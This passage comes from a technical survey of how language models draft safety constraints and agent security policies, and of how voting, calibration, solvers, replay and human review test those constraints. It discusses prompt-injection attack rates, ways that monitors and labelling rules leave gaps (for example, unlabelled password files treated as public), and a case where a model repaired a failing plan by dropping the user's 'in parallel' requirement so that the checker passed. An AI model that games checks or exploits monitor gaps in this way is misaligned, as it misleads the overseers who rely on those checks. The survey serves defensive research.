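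*Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) compares filters that do and don't rank obstacles by importance, using a robot that has to avoid three of them. The robot sometimes touched the more important obstacles when the filter didn't rank them. With the ranking, it always avoided the most important one, and any violations involved the other two.

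Feng and colleagues' filter doesn't rank limits by importance. It scores a path only by its smallest margin, so hitting a wall counts as no worse than driving the same distance onto a forbidden rug. Suppose the filter finds only two paths. One goes 5 centimetres into the wall and 5 centimetres onto the rug. The other clears the wall by 10 centimetres but goes 20 centimetres onto the rug. The filter would choose the first path and hit the wall, because that path's worst violation is smaller.

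### Robots that stop making progress

Relaxing constraints helps only when they conflict. If the model needlessly forbids a doorway, the robot can satisfy both K and M by standing still outside it, so the filter doesn't relax anything.

In their simulations, Feng and colleagues stopped each run after 35 seconds and recorded why the robot had failed to reach its goal:

| Type of instruction | Obeyed and reached the goal | Ran out of time because the forbidden area was too large | Ran out of time because the filter kept overriding the planner |
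|---|---|---|---|
| Don't go beneath something | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Keep a set distance | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Several rules at once | 73% | 13% | 7% |
| Vague hints | 60% | 20% | 20% |

These groups contain only 10 to 25 runs each, so 10% can mean a single run. In the last column, the robot failed even though a permitted route existed, so a more accurate constraint might not have helped.

A person could free a stalled robot by deleting the model-written constraint, much as Trident's user approves a blocked call. The robot would still have to obey K, but if the model had been right about the hazard, the robot would lose the extra protection.

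## Comparing several drafts and bounding the risk of a wrong one

An outer limit written by people caps the damage from a wrong constraint, but it doesn't make the constraint more likely to be right. The easiest way to improve the constraint is to query the language model several times and compare the answers. Brunke and colleagues did this for their robot arm, taking the majority answer to each question about an object.

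Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether water may pass above a laptop, and is wrong 10% of the time. With three answers, the majority is wrong if exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If a model answers 10% of questions wrong and its errors are independent, taking the majority of three answers cuts the error rate to 2.8%. If the three answers are always right or wrong together, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time. Real cases usually lie in between. Suppose the model gets 5% of questions wrong every time, and random mistakes on the rest bring its total error rate to 10%. The majority of three answers is then wrong about 5.8% of the time, and adding more votes cannot bring that below 5%.

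Instead of taking a vote, a designer can keep every hazard that any of the three drafts lists. If the drafts' errors are independent, all three would omit a needed constraint only 0.1% of the time, but the filter would also enforce every needless constraint that any draft added. A designer can also accept only unanimous answers, which would give the right answer 72.9% of the time, a wrong one 0.1% of the time, and no answer the remaining 27%.

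### Joining the drafts together

Formulas are harder to compare than yes-or-no answers, because two that look different can mean the same thing. For example, G(!purple) & G(!brown) and G(!(purple | brown)) both keep a vehicle out of the purple and brown regions of a map. Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, describe a system that groups formulas by meaning. It turns a written requirement into a controller for a simulated vehicle in five steps:

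1. DeepSeek V4 Pro translates the requirement into LTL ten times.
2. Software discards any formula that is malformed, mentions an unknown region or is impossible to satisfy.
3. It puts logically equivalent formulas into groups and ranks the groups by size.
4. It takes one formula from each of the k largest groups and joins them with "and".
5. It searches for a controller that provably satisfies the combined formula from the vehicle's starting position. If it finds none, the system abstains.

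The combined formula only has to be at least as strict as what the user meant, so that any behaviour it permits also satisfies the intended requirement. Suppose the user wants the vehicle to avoid both the purple and brown regions, but six drafts forbid only purple and four forbid only brown. A vote would let the vehicle into the brown region, but requiring both formulas to hold gives exactly what the user meant, even though every draft is wrong. Combining drafts won't keep the vehicle out of the brown region if none of them mentions it.

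A larger k makes the combined formula stricter. This catches more errors, but it can also leave the vehicle with no way to satisfy the formula.

### Choosing the cut-off by conformal calibration

Bayat and Jungers choose k by conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses past cases with known answers to limit the error rate on a new one. The designers first collect n requirements and the correct formula for each. For each value of k, they run the system on all n and count the errors, E. An error means that the system issued a controller although the combined formula didn't guarantee the intended requirement. Abstaining never counts as an error. If r is the risk they are willing to accept, they choose the smallest k for which

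(E + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ r

With 300 requirements and an accepted risk of 15%, this allows 44 errors. Adding 1 to the error count treats the next requirement, whose correct formula nobody has written down, as an error.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the n known cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new case is therefore equally likely to be any of the n + 1. If someone knew all n + 1 answers and chose the smallest k with an average error rate of at most r, the chance of an error on the new case would be at most r. The actual rule counts the new case as an error, so it never chooses a smaller k than this person would. A larger k never adds errors, because it gives a stricter formula that still guarantees whatever the looser one did, and a system that abstains at one value of k also abstains at every larger one. The actual rule's chance of an error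 on the new case is therefore also at most r.

If the search for a controller is also sound, the result is

P(the system issues a controller and the controller violates the intended requirement) ≤ r

Within its assumptions, this is the kind of bound on a language model's errors that Du and Chan found missing.

The tests used 4,736 written requirements, which express 1,126 different formulas. Bayat and Jungers calibrated on 300 of the formulas and tested on the other 826. All percentages below are shares of the test requirements:

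| Method | Accepted risk | Controllers issued | Controllers issued from a formula that didn't guarantee the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draft | No limit | 88.5% | 22.7% |
| Combined drafts | 25% | 89.5% | 22.9% |
| Combined drafts | 20% | 86.3% | 16.4% |
| Combined drafts | 15% | 84.6% | 13.5% |
| Combined drafts | 10% | 0% | 0% |

At an accepted risk of 15%, calibration set k to 3, and the system abstained on 15.4% of requirements. Most of these abstentions were probably not due to translation, since the search also failed for about 12% of the correct formulas.

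The 15% bound applies to the chance that the system issues a controller and gets it wrong, not to the error rate among the controllers it issues. That rate was 16% in this test (13.5 divided by 84.6), so a user who receives a controller faces a slightly higher risk than the bound states.

At an accepted risk of 10%, no value of k passed, so the system abstained every time. Even joining all the drafts guaranteed the intended requirement in only 82% of cases, up from 73% with the largest group alone. If each draft independently had a 30% chance of falling short, all ten would do so about six times in a million. Some of the 18% of failures may be mistakes in the benchmark's own answers, since people reviewed only part of it. But 18% is so far above six in a million that the drafts must often have shared the same mistake.

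### When the calibration no longer applies

Exchangeability fails when the requirements in use differ from those in the calibration set. Suppose a system errs on 5% of simple requirements and 40% of those containing "unless". If one in ten calibration requirements contains "unless", the overall error rate is 8.5%. If half of users' requirements contain it, the rate rises to 22.5%, and the change can't be detected from the calibration set.

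The same problem arises if the designers switch to another model, rewrite the prompt or give the vehicle a different map. An attacker who looks for wordings that the model misreads also breaks the assumption. Even when the assumption holds, the bound is an average over all requirements, so one kind of requirement could fail nearly every time.

Calibration is practical for a vehicle that handles thousands of similar requests on one map. Calibrating a household robot would require people to write correct constraints for hundreds of scenes that resemble homes the designers have never visited.

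### Accepting only translations that agree

Amazon sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules, such as an airline's refund terms. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works. A language model first translates the company's document into logical rules. Several models (three in the tests) then separately translate each chatbot answer into a premise and a conclusion. For "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the premise is that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion is that the visitor may enter. A solver compares the translations and, if enough of them agree, checks whether the conclusion follows from the rules.

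An and colleagues tested ARc on 563 answers, three times each. Of the 1,689 resulting decisions, 1,131 concerned valid answers and 558 concerned answers that ARc should not have approved:

| Agreement required | Valid answers approved | Other answers approved | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one translation) | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) | 98.4% |
| Two of three | 191 (16.9%) | 14 (2.5%) | 99.2% |
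| All three | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 99.4% |

Soundness here is 100% minus the share of all decisions that wrongly approved an answer, so a system that approved nothing would score 100%. The share of approved answers that were valid is lower. Requiring all three translations to agree raised it only from 92.2% to 94.4%, because this removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals but also 148 of the 317 right ones.

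Some of those errors may have come from the rules, which a model wrote once and nobody corrected before this test. Translating an answer three times can't fix a faulty rule, because ARc checks each translation against the same rules.

An and colleagues consider ARc's low approval rate acceptable because the chatbot can revise a rejected answer or pass the customer to a person. On real company documents, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers ARc approved from 9% to 46%. A robot already in motion has less time for such revisions.

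### Whether separate drafts make separate mistakes

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. Some had proposed N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs and takes the majority output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

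Each program was very reliable on its own. Over a million tests, six never failed and each of the others passed more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. One shared mistake concerned the angle at one of three points on a straight line. That angle can be either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. Knight and Leveson believed that their specification was clear and that the shared mistakes came from hard parts of the problem.

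In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The 48 programs that passed the entry test failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs were supposed to find the smallest circle containing three points but computed the circle passing through all three, which is too large if the points form a long, thin triangle. This mistake appeared in programs in all three programming languages and from several companies' agents.

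Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one program to 131 for a majority vote of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a trio made, but not mistakes that two of them shared.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared the actual improvement from voting among programs with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Across 224 programming problems and twelve models, voting among three programs achieved 43% of the expected improvement. The figure fell below 30% when the same model wrote all the programs. Designs like Bayat and Jungers's, where one model writes all ten drafts, may therefore also gain much less than independence would predict.

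Using different models helps only partly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

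Newer models show the same pattern. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. Every model failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy. A rule that accepts only unanimous answers could still reject some of these failures, because the models may give different wrong answers.

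Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If both accept a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, then

P(both accept) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims, both accept 1% of them when their errors are independent and 4.2% when the correlation between their errors is 0.36. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each checker's error rate reduces it to 2.0%, so making the checkers more accurate can help more than making their errors less correlated.

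Gorbett and colleagues found much the same when they tested 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

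### A stable reading can still be wrong

Voting can choose a wrong specification over a right one. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, asked a model to specify a program that finds the last place in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or returns −1 if there is no such place. Of 30 drafts, eight shared a fault that allowed −1 even when such a place existed, and only five were right. The eight formed the largest group, so a vote would have chosen the faulty specification.

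One method has the model write each specification in two artificial languages. The languages can express the same things but use differently structured components, so the model can't reuse the structure of one draft in the other. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best of three simpler methods, this increased the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of programming tasks and 42.9% on another.

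Both versions still come from the same sentence and the same model, so both can contain the same misunderstanding. Agreement between drafts is evidence that the model interprets the sentence consistently, but it is much weaker evidence that its interpretation matches what the user meant or that the resulting constraint prevents harm.

Ten drafts of RoboGuard's doorway rule, for example, would probably all have followed the pattern in the designers' prompt and let the robot linger in the doorway. More drafts of Sapien's hotel policy would probably have repeated the mismatched name, because the model writing them had no access to the database.

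Disagreement between drafts can be more useful than agreement, because it can reveal that an instruction is ambiguous. If half the constraints drafted for "keep away from the stove" forbid only the space above it and the other half also forbid the floor around it, the system can ask the user which is right before the robot moves.

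## Testing a drafted rule with proofs, counterexamples and replay

Several drafts from one model can agree and still share a misreading, so a stronger test compares the draft with a separate reference. The reference can be a condition the rule must satisfy, a list of outcomes it must never permit, or a record of what happened when an agent acted without the rule. Trident's containment checks, for example, use a solver to compare each drafted policy with a root policy that people wrote. How much such a test shows depends on who wrote the reference.

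### When the model writes both the rule and its conditions

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, start from a security request in ordinary language, such as that an agent must not email anyone outside the company. They turn it into a policy in four steps:

1. A model writes the policy as a Python function that allows or denies a proposed action. In a separate call, a model writes the conditions that the function must satisfy.
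2. A model lists ambiguities in the request, and the user resolves them.
3. A model writes test cases and revises the function until it passes them.
4. Nagini, a verifier for Python programs, tries to prove that the function satisfies the conditions. If the proof fails, the model receives the error and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.

The proof has the form {P} code {Q}, which means that if P is true before the code runs, Q is true afterwards. For the email rule, Q might be that the function returns "deny" whenever any recipient is outside the company. The proof would fail if the function checked only the first recipient, a bug that a handful of test emails could easily miss.

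If the model treats every address ending in "company.com" as internal and writes this into both the function and the condition, the proof succeeds even though the rule lets the agent write to someone at evilcompany.com. Because the same model wrote both, the proof shows only that the code matches the model's interpretation of the request. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on users checking by hand that the conditions express what they meant.

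Asking the user for clarification can give the model information that no proof could, such as the fact that contractors count as outsiders. When no user is available, however, VeriGuard has a model choose the most plausible answers to the clarifying questions. Testing is less effective against misreadings, because a model also decides the right answer to each test, but it does catch functions that crash or mishandle an empty list.

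On Agent Security Bench, which includes prompt injections and planted memories, attacks succeeded 50 to 64% of the time without a defence, depending on the model, and never with VeriGuard. A simpler guardrail, in which a model judges whether each action complies, also stopped every attack, but agents completed 40 to 68% of their tasks with it, compared with 57 to 85% with VeriGuard.

The proof probably contributed little to this result. When Miculicich and colleagues added the steps one at a time, the first draft of the policy cut the attack success rate from 53.5% to about 10%, and later steps brought it to zero before they added formal verification. The proof could still matter for inputs outside the benchmark.

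The proof also covers only part of what happens at runtime. A model first reads the agent's text, extracts details such as the recipients, and passes them to the function. If the model overlooks a recipient, the function will correctly approve an incomplete list.

### Searching a set of rules for gaps

Rules that look right one at a time can conflict or leave gaps when combined. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft the whole set before deployment and uses a solver to search it for such problems. The model works from tool specifications and records of harmless tasks and successful attacks. It writes rules about a fixed list of facts, each with a few possible values, such as whether the user's task authorises a tool, or whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted text. One rule forbids overwriting a GitHub repository by force unless the user's task calls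 for it.

Since there are finitely many combinations of facts, the solver can cover them all. For each security assertion A, fixed in advance, it looks for facts r and a decision v such that

r is possible, the rules give decision v for r, and A(r, v) is false

Suppose A forbids sending messages to any address taken from text an attacker planted, but a drafted rule allows replies to anyone in the inbox. The solver could return a reply to the attacker's address as a counterexample, and the model would have to revise the rule. Administrators review the rules once the solver finds no more counterexamples.

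The model can't pass this check by rewriting the assertions, but the check misses any gap that violates none of them. The records help because a successful attack is evidence of a missing rule, and a blocked harmless task is evidence of one that is too strict. The model's instructions let it use attack records only to tighten the rules, so that an attacker's text never justifies a new permission.

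For their main tests, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to draft the rules over ten rounds, with people reviewing them. On AgentDyn, the benchmark where agents must replan, this cut successful attacks from between 3.6 and 11.1% to below 1% for all four agents tested. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, different ways of producing the rules compare as follows:

| Rules | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
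|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Drafted by GPT-5.5 in ten rounds, with human review | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Drafted by DeepSeek-V4-Pro in five rounds, without review | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| Drafted for AgentDojo instead, with human review | 10.0% | 0.0% |

The unreviewed rules were also written by a different model using half the training data, so the table doesn't isolate the reviewers' effect. Without review, two other models wrote rules that let the agent complete only about 30% of tasks. The last row has the best security score because the rules refused nearly everything. The model learned what to permit from records of harmless tasks, and it had none for these tools.

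Even the 60% may overstate performance on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues split the benchmark by task-attack pairs, not by task. The completion rates are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests that the test half included all 60 of AgentDyn's tasks. If so, the model had probably refined its rules on many of the same tasks, paired with other attacks.

### Invariants that a user states

A proof is more informative if a person writes the property and the model only has to prove it. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that run shell commands. A command's text doesn't reliably show its effects, because the same upload command can send a harmless report or a stolen one. Tether therefore runs each command in a sandbox, infers from its system calls what the command read, copied or sent, and makes the changes permanent only if the policy permits them all.

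Every file has a confidentiality label: Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret. Labels follow the data, so if an agent copies a Sensitive inventory into a Public report, the report becomes Sensitive. The policy then blocks uploading the report, which it would have allowed before the copy.

A user can state an invariant, a property that must hold after any sequence of permitted actions. For example, an agent that starts without Secret data must never take any into its context, the text its model works from. A language model then either writes a proof in Lean or looks for a sequence of actions that breaks the invariant.

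The proof is by induction. The invariant holds at the start, so it is enough to show that no single permitted action can break it. Reading a file is one of the two actions that bring data into the context, and it changes the context's label as follows:

new label = the higher of the old label and the file's label

The policy permits a read only if the file's label is Sensitive or lower. If the label before the read is also Sensitive or lower, so is the label after it. The same argument works for data received from the network, and the result holds for sequences of any length.

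Lean checks every step of the proof, so the proof can be trusted even though a model wrote it. The invariant must still be right, but one sentence about Secret data is much easier to check than the policy's 24 rules. Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for this policy. They had developed the policy with a model's help by repeatedly revising it, running it on benchmark recordings and rechecking the invariants.

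The policy blocked all 344 attacks that Tether could model and 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Given the same rules, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model judges each command, caught 89.2% of the attacks and blocked 3.5% of the harmless runs. Tether's figures may overstate its performance, since the researchers had used benchmark recordings to refine the policy. The figures also exclude runs with background processes or databases, and attacks that break no rule about where data goes, such as a malicious edit to a file the agent is allowed to change. Sistla and colleagues report that 28.2% of runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other require a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can make.

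The proofs also don't check whether the labels are correct. In the benchmark policy, a file that matches no labelling rule counts as Public. If no rule matches a file of passwords, the agent can read and upload it without breaking the invariant about Secret data.

Proofs about barrier functions have the same limit. In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) have a model propose functions that certify safety or stability, then use solvers or Lean to check every condition each function must meet. They verified functions for 81 of 105 benchmark problems. In one problem, the hazard is a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2), and the model proposed h = 1 − x₁² − x₂². The proofs show that h is valid for the modelled dynamics, since it is negative throughout the hazard and the system can't leave the region where it is at least zero. But the disc was an input, so the proofs don't check whether it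 matches the real hazard. If the hazard's true radius were 2, every proof would still be correct, but the hazard would overlap the region that h marks as safe.

### Replaying a rule on recorded episodes

A record of an agent's actions and what followed can contradict a model's reading of a rule, even without a written specification. *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such records to test constraints for agents in text-based simulations. In ScienceWorld, a simulated school laboratory, an agent may have to select the thermometer before selecting the object under test, and the wrong order can end the episode at once.

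The model compares failed and successful episodes, picks one of six rule types, such as "A must come before B", and fills in the details. Code compiles the result into a filter, replays it on the recorded episodes and notes which actions it would have blocked. MetaAct accepts the constraint if it meets three thresholds:

- It blocks something in at least 30% of the failed episodes.
- It blocks at most 15% of the actions that changed anything, counting successful episodes and failed ones that scored well enough.
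- It blocks at most 10% of the actions in successful episodes.

If the constraint fails, the model receives examples of actions that the constraint wrongly blocked or allowed, and can try again for up to three rounds. None of this requires running the agent again.

Agents broke the rule in 70% of ScienceWorld episodes whether or not it was in their prompt, but never broke it with the filter. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the filter cut the share of episodes with a violation from 40% to 1%.

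Zhao and colleagues then replayed both accepted and rejected constraints on episodes that hadn't influenced the decision. Accepted constraints blocked correct actions 6.5% of the time, compared with 23.1% for rejected ones. The rate of what the paper calls catastrophic blocking was 0.2% for accepted constraints and 10.0% for rejected ones. Replay is therefore good at finding constraints that would block correct actions. Both measures cover over-blocking, though, so a filter with no constraints would score zero on each.

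### What would reveal a missing constraint

A recording can expose a missing constraint only if it includes the harm that the constraint would have prevented. If the missing constraint leads to an accident in one episode in 1,000, the chance that 300 recorded episodes contain no such accident is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. At one accident in 100 episodes, the chance is still about 5%.

MetaAct's first threshold would also reject constraints that target only rare hazards. If one kind of accident accounts for only one in ten recorded failures, a constraint aimed at that accident alone fails the threshold, however serious the accident is. This is reasonable for a shopping agent that repeats useless clicks, but not for a robot that once left a stove on.

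The results suggest that MetaAct missed many constraints. In the main ScienceWorld tests, it produced constraints for only 10 of 30 task types. In 71% of rejections, the proposed constraint blocked nothing in the failed episodes, so the model had identified a mistake but hadn't written a rule that caught it. Removing the replay check raised coverage of failures from 21% to 43%, but it also raised harmful blocking from zero to 6.9%.

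Zhao and colleagues came closest to measuring omissions by comparing the generated constraints with hand-written ones. For the ordering rules in ScienceWorld, the generated constraints blocked only 81.2% of what the hand-written ones blocked, and nothing that the hand-written ones allowed. This comparison works only where a person has already thought of the rule.

Designers can also look for omissions by using accident reports from other sites, by staging hazards, as Ravichandran and colleagues did for CORE, or by asking people who never saw the model's draft to list the dangers in a scene. Each method can reveal a hazard that the model left out. A successful replay of ordinary days in a kitchen where nothing caught fire is much weaker evidence that the rules cover fires.

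### A repair that dropped "in parallel"

Sending counterexamples back to the model helps it fix a draft, but the model may fix the reported problem by giving up something the checker doesn't test. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports this in a system that plans for several machines at once. A model turns a request into a plan of steps that run in sequence or in parallel. It also writes formulas in signal temporal logic, which adds clock times and measured quantities to LTL. One program looks for contradictions between the plan and the formulas. Another searches for actual movements that satisfy both, and reports what went wrong if it fails.

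In their main example, two trucks must drive to their destinations in parallel, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least a metre apart. Their straight routes cross, and at 1 metre per second both trucks reach the crossing at the same moment. The program reports a violation of

G(|p₁ − p₂| ≥ 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the trucks' positions. The model's first repair sends one truck on a 37-metre detour, which takes too long. Its second gives each truck a 20-metre route, and the trucks stay about 7 metres apart. Both repairs keep the trucks moving in parallel.

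In other runs, the model responded to collision reports by sending the trucks one after the other, although the user had asked for them to move in parallel. This removed the collision, so the program found valid movements and reported no error. None of the formulas given for the example requires parallel movement. It is part of the plan, which the model may rewrite during a repair.

The 20-second deadline would have ruled out the change in the main example, because making two straight trips of about 14 metres one after the other takes 28 seconds. The faulty repair can therefore pass only if the deadline is looser or the model leaves it out of the formulas.

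Across seven scenes, GPT-5 produced plans with valid movements in 91.4% of 140 runs. The researchers checked the plans with scripts and by hand, and found that those in 87.9% of runs also satisfied the original request. About one in 26 plans that passed the software's checks therefore failed to do what was asked. None of these was in the truck scene, so the failure there presumably came from one of the study's other models or setups. The repair loop is still useful, because the success rate fell to 54.3% when the model couldn't replan after a failure.

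Designers could make this failure less likely by writing the user's requirements as formulas before any repair begins and preventing the model from changing those formulas. For the trucks, one formula could require each truck to set off before the other arrives. The checker would then reject a plan that ran the trucks in sequence, but this depends on somebody noticing that "in parallel" needs its own formula.

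## What human reviewers can check in a drafted constraint

A solver won't report that a formula for "in parallel" is missing unless somebody has asked for one. A person reading the draft might notice, so several designs include human review. In *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2024), a robot's designer checks each rule before the robot starts work. In CSAgent, described in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), app developers do the checking. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells AgentCore Policy, which drafts rules from plain English. It is meant for security, compliance and operations teams, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Conseca, which writes a policy for each task, can also show that policy to the user.

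| Design | Who reviews | When | What they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety chip | A designer who knows LTL | Before the robot starts work | An English sentence and its formula |
| CSAgent | The app's developers | Before release, and after updates | A file of rules for each function of the app |
| AgentCore Policy | Company staff | Before a rule takes effect | One or more drafts, with automatic warnings |
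| Conseca | The user (optional), or an auditor | Before the task, or afterwards | Rules, each with a written reason |

Human review takes time, so it suits constraints drafted in advance but is impractical for a robot like CORE, which revises its constraints from new camera images as it drives.

### What the reviewers compare

With the safety chip, the designer writes a rule in English, such as that the robot must enter the bedroom before the living room. A language model matches the places to a fixed vocabulary and translates the sentence into LTL. A natural translation is

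!living_room U bedroom

where U means "until". The formula keeps the robot out of the living room until it has reached the bedroom. But LTL's standard "until" also requires the robot to reach the bedroom eventually, so a robot that spent the whole task in the kitchen would break the rule. A reviewer has to know this to catch the mistake, and Yang and colleagues do require knowledge of the formal language. They argue that checking a formula is easier than writing one, even for experts. The check covers whether each formula matches its sentence, but not whether the designer thought of every sentence the home needs.

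CSAgent's developers have more to read. A model predicts why a user might want each action and writes separate conditions for each purpose. For deleting a file, one example has these rules:

| User's purpose | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Clear out temporary files | The file is in a temporary folder and is old enough |
| Delete a particular file | The user named the file, and the system doesn't depend on it |
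| Remove duplicates | The files are confirmed duplicates or outdated, and a recent backup exists |

The average number of such policies per app ranged from 13 to 150 across three benchmarks. Gong and colleagues call manual review labour-intensive because it requires experts who know both the app and its security. In their tests, attacks succeeded between 0.1% and 2% of the time. Those tests used policies straight from the model, so the results don't measure the effect of human review.

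One review of a CSAgent policy covers every user of the app. Approval of a policy written for a single task is less useful, because the next draft may differ. When Gong and colleagues had a model repeatedly write policies for the same functions, the drafts' average similarity was only 0.76 out of 1, even at the least random setting.

AgentCore Policy lets staff describe one rule at a time. In an example from AWS's *Writing policies in natural language*, an agent called refund-agent may process refunds of less than $500. The tool converts this into Cedar, AWS's policy language. Slightly simplified, the result is:

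permit process_refund when username == "refund-agent" and amount < 500

AWS also uses automated reasoning to flag drafts that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. A draft has no effect until a person creates a policy from it, and the system deletes drafts after seven days, according to AWS's *StartPolicyGeneration* documentation. AWS suggests that teams test the policy in a mode that only logs its decisions before they enforce it.

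The refund rule matches the sentence it was drafted from, so a reviewer comparing the two would approve it. But it limits the size of each refund, not the number of refunds, so on its own it would let the agent pay the same customer $499 a hundred times. AWS's guide lists missing conditions among the common mistakes. It also recommends "when the email contains @example.com" as a clear condition, but that would accept addresses at lookalike domains, as Conseca's "@work.com" pattern does.

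Conseca's written reasons are easier to read than its rules, but they can mislead. In the example about urgent work emails, according to the reason given for the email rule, the recipient must be on the work email list, but the rule's pattern doesn't check that list. A reviewer who read only the reason would think the rule stricter than it is. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts, or possibly software, to check that each reason matches its rule. Tsai and Bagdasarian also expect users to tire less of approving task-specific policies than of other confirmation requests, but they haven't tested this with users.

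### The case for leaving people out

Tiffany and colleagues argue that Sapien gives strong protection "without humans writing or auditing policies". When its monitor blocks a call, it notifies the agent rather than the user, because asking the user would shift enforcement onto them. Sapien's unreviewed policies blocked most attacks even in the worst-case tests.

Reviewers might not have improved those results much, because only a small share of the failures came from needlessly loose rules, which a careful reader could have tightened.

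However, the tests don't show how often a user would have caught a misread request. If a policy lets the agent delete the wrong report, the user may be the only one who can tell. Tiffany and colleagues also allow for human confirmation in high-stakes cases. Whether a large bank transfer needs confirmation depends on how easily it can be reversed and how much risk the user accepts, which can't be determined from the request alone. They suggest handling confirmation in a separate step after Sapien's check.

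### Whether people can judge a formal rule

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found little evidence for the common claim that people can read formal rules. None of the 25 papers they reviewed that made this claim about temporal logic included a test on anyone but its own authors. Siu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods.

Each participant saw 30 maps from a grid-based game of capture the flag. Each map came with a specification in signal temporal logic (STL) that limited how the blue team could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a plan that would lose.

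On average, they were right 45% of the time. Guessing at random among the three answers would score 33%, but answering "valid" every time would score about 50%, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants leaned towards answering "valid", and they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the blue team to lose. For a safety filter this is the worse kind of mistake, because the reviewer approves a rule that permits harm. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped once they found one winning plan, without considering all the plans the rules allowed.

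Familiarity with formal methods correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.28), and participants who had it were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Specifications appeared as raw formulas, indented English or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy.

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same laboratory, tested whether working through examples would help. Each of 55 adults judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%. Two of the three groups had to draw paths for the robot before answering. They needed three paths that obeyed the specification and won to call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost to call it invalid.

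| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered without drawing paths | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, and learned whether each one obeyed the rules | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, even after Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up. The paths people drew help explain why drawing didn't help more. When a specification was faulty, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to find winning paths, but missed the losing ones. One participant had a better approach, imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and looking for a way the rules would let it.

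These were mostly newcomers judging an abstract game in a single session. A security engineer reading the refund rule has an easier job, as does a designer who only compares a formula with a sentence. More encouragingly, *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that people with no training in logic could write and interpret temporal-logic queries about an agent's behaviour. But a query only has to describe the behaviour someone wants to see, whereas approving a rule means considering everything it allows. Even with queries, some participants didn't understand the constraints on the agent's path and mostly ignored them.

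### Approving one action at a time

Another option is to ask the user about each risky action as it comes up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

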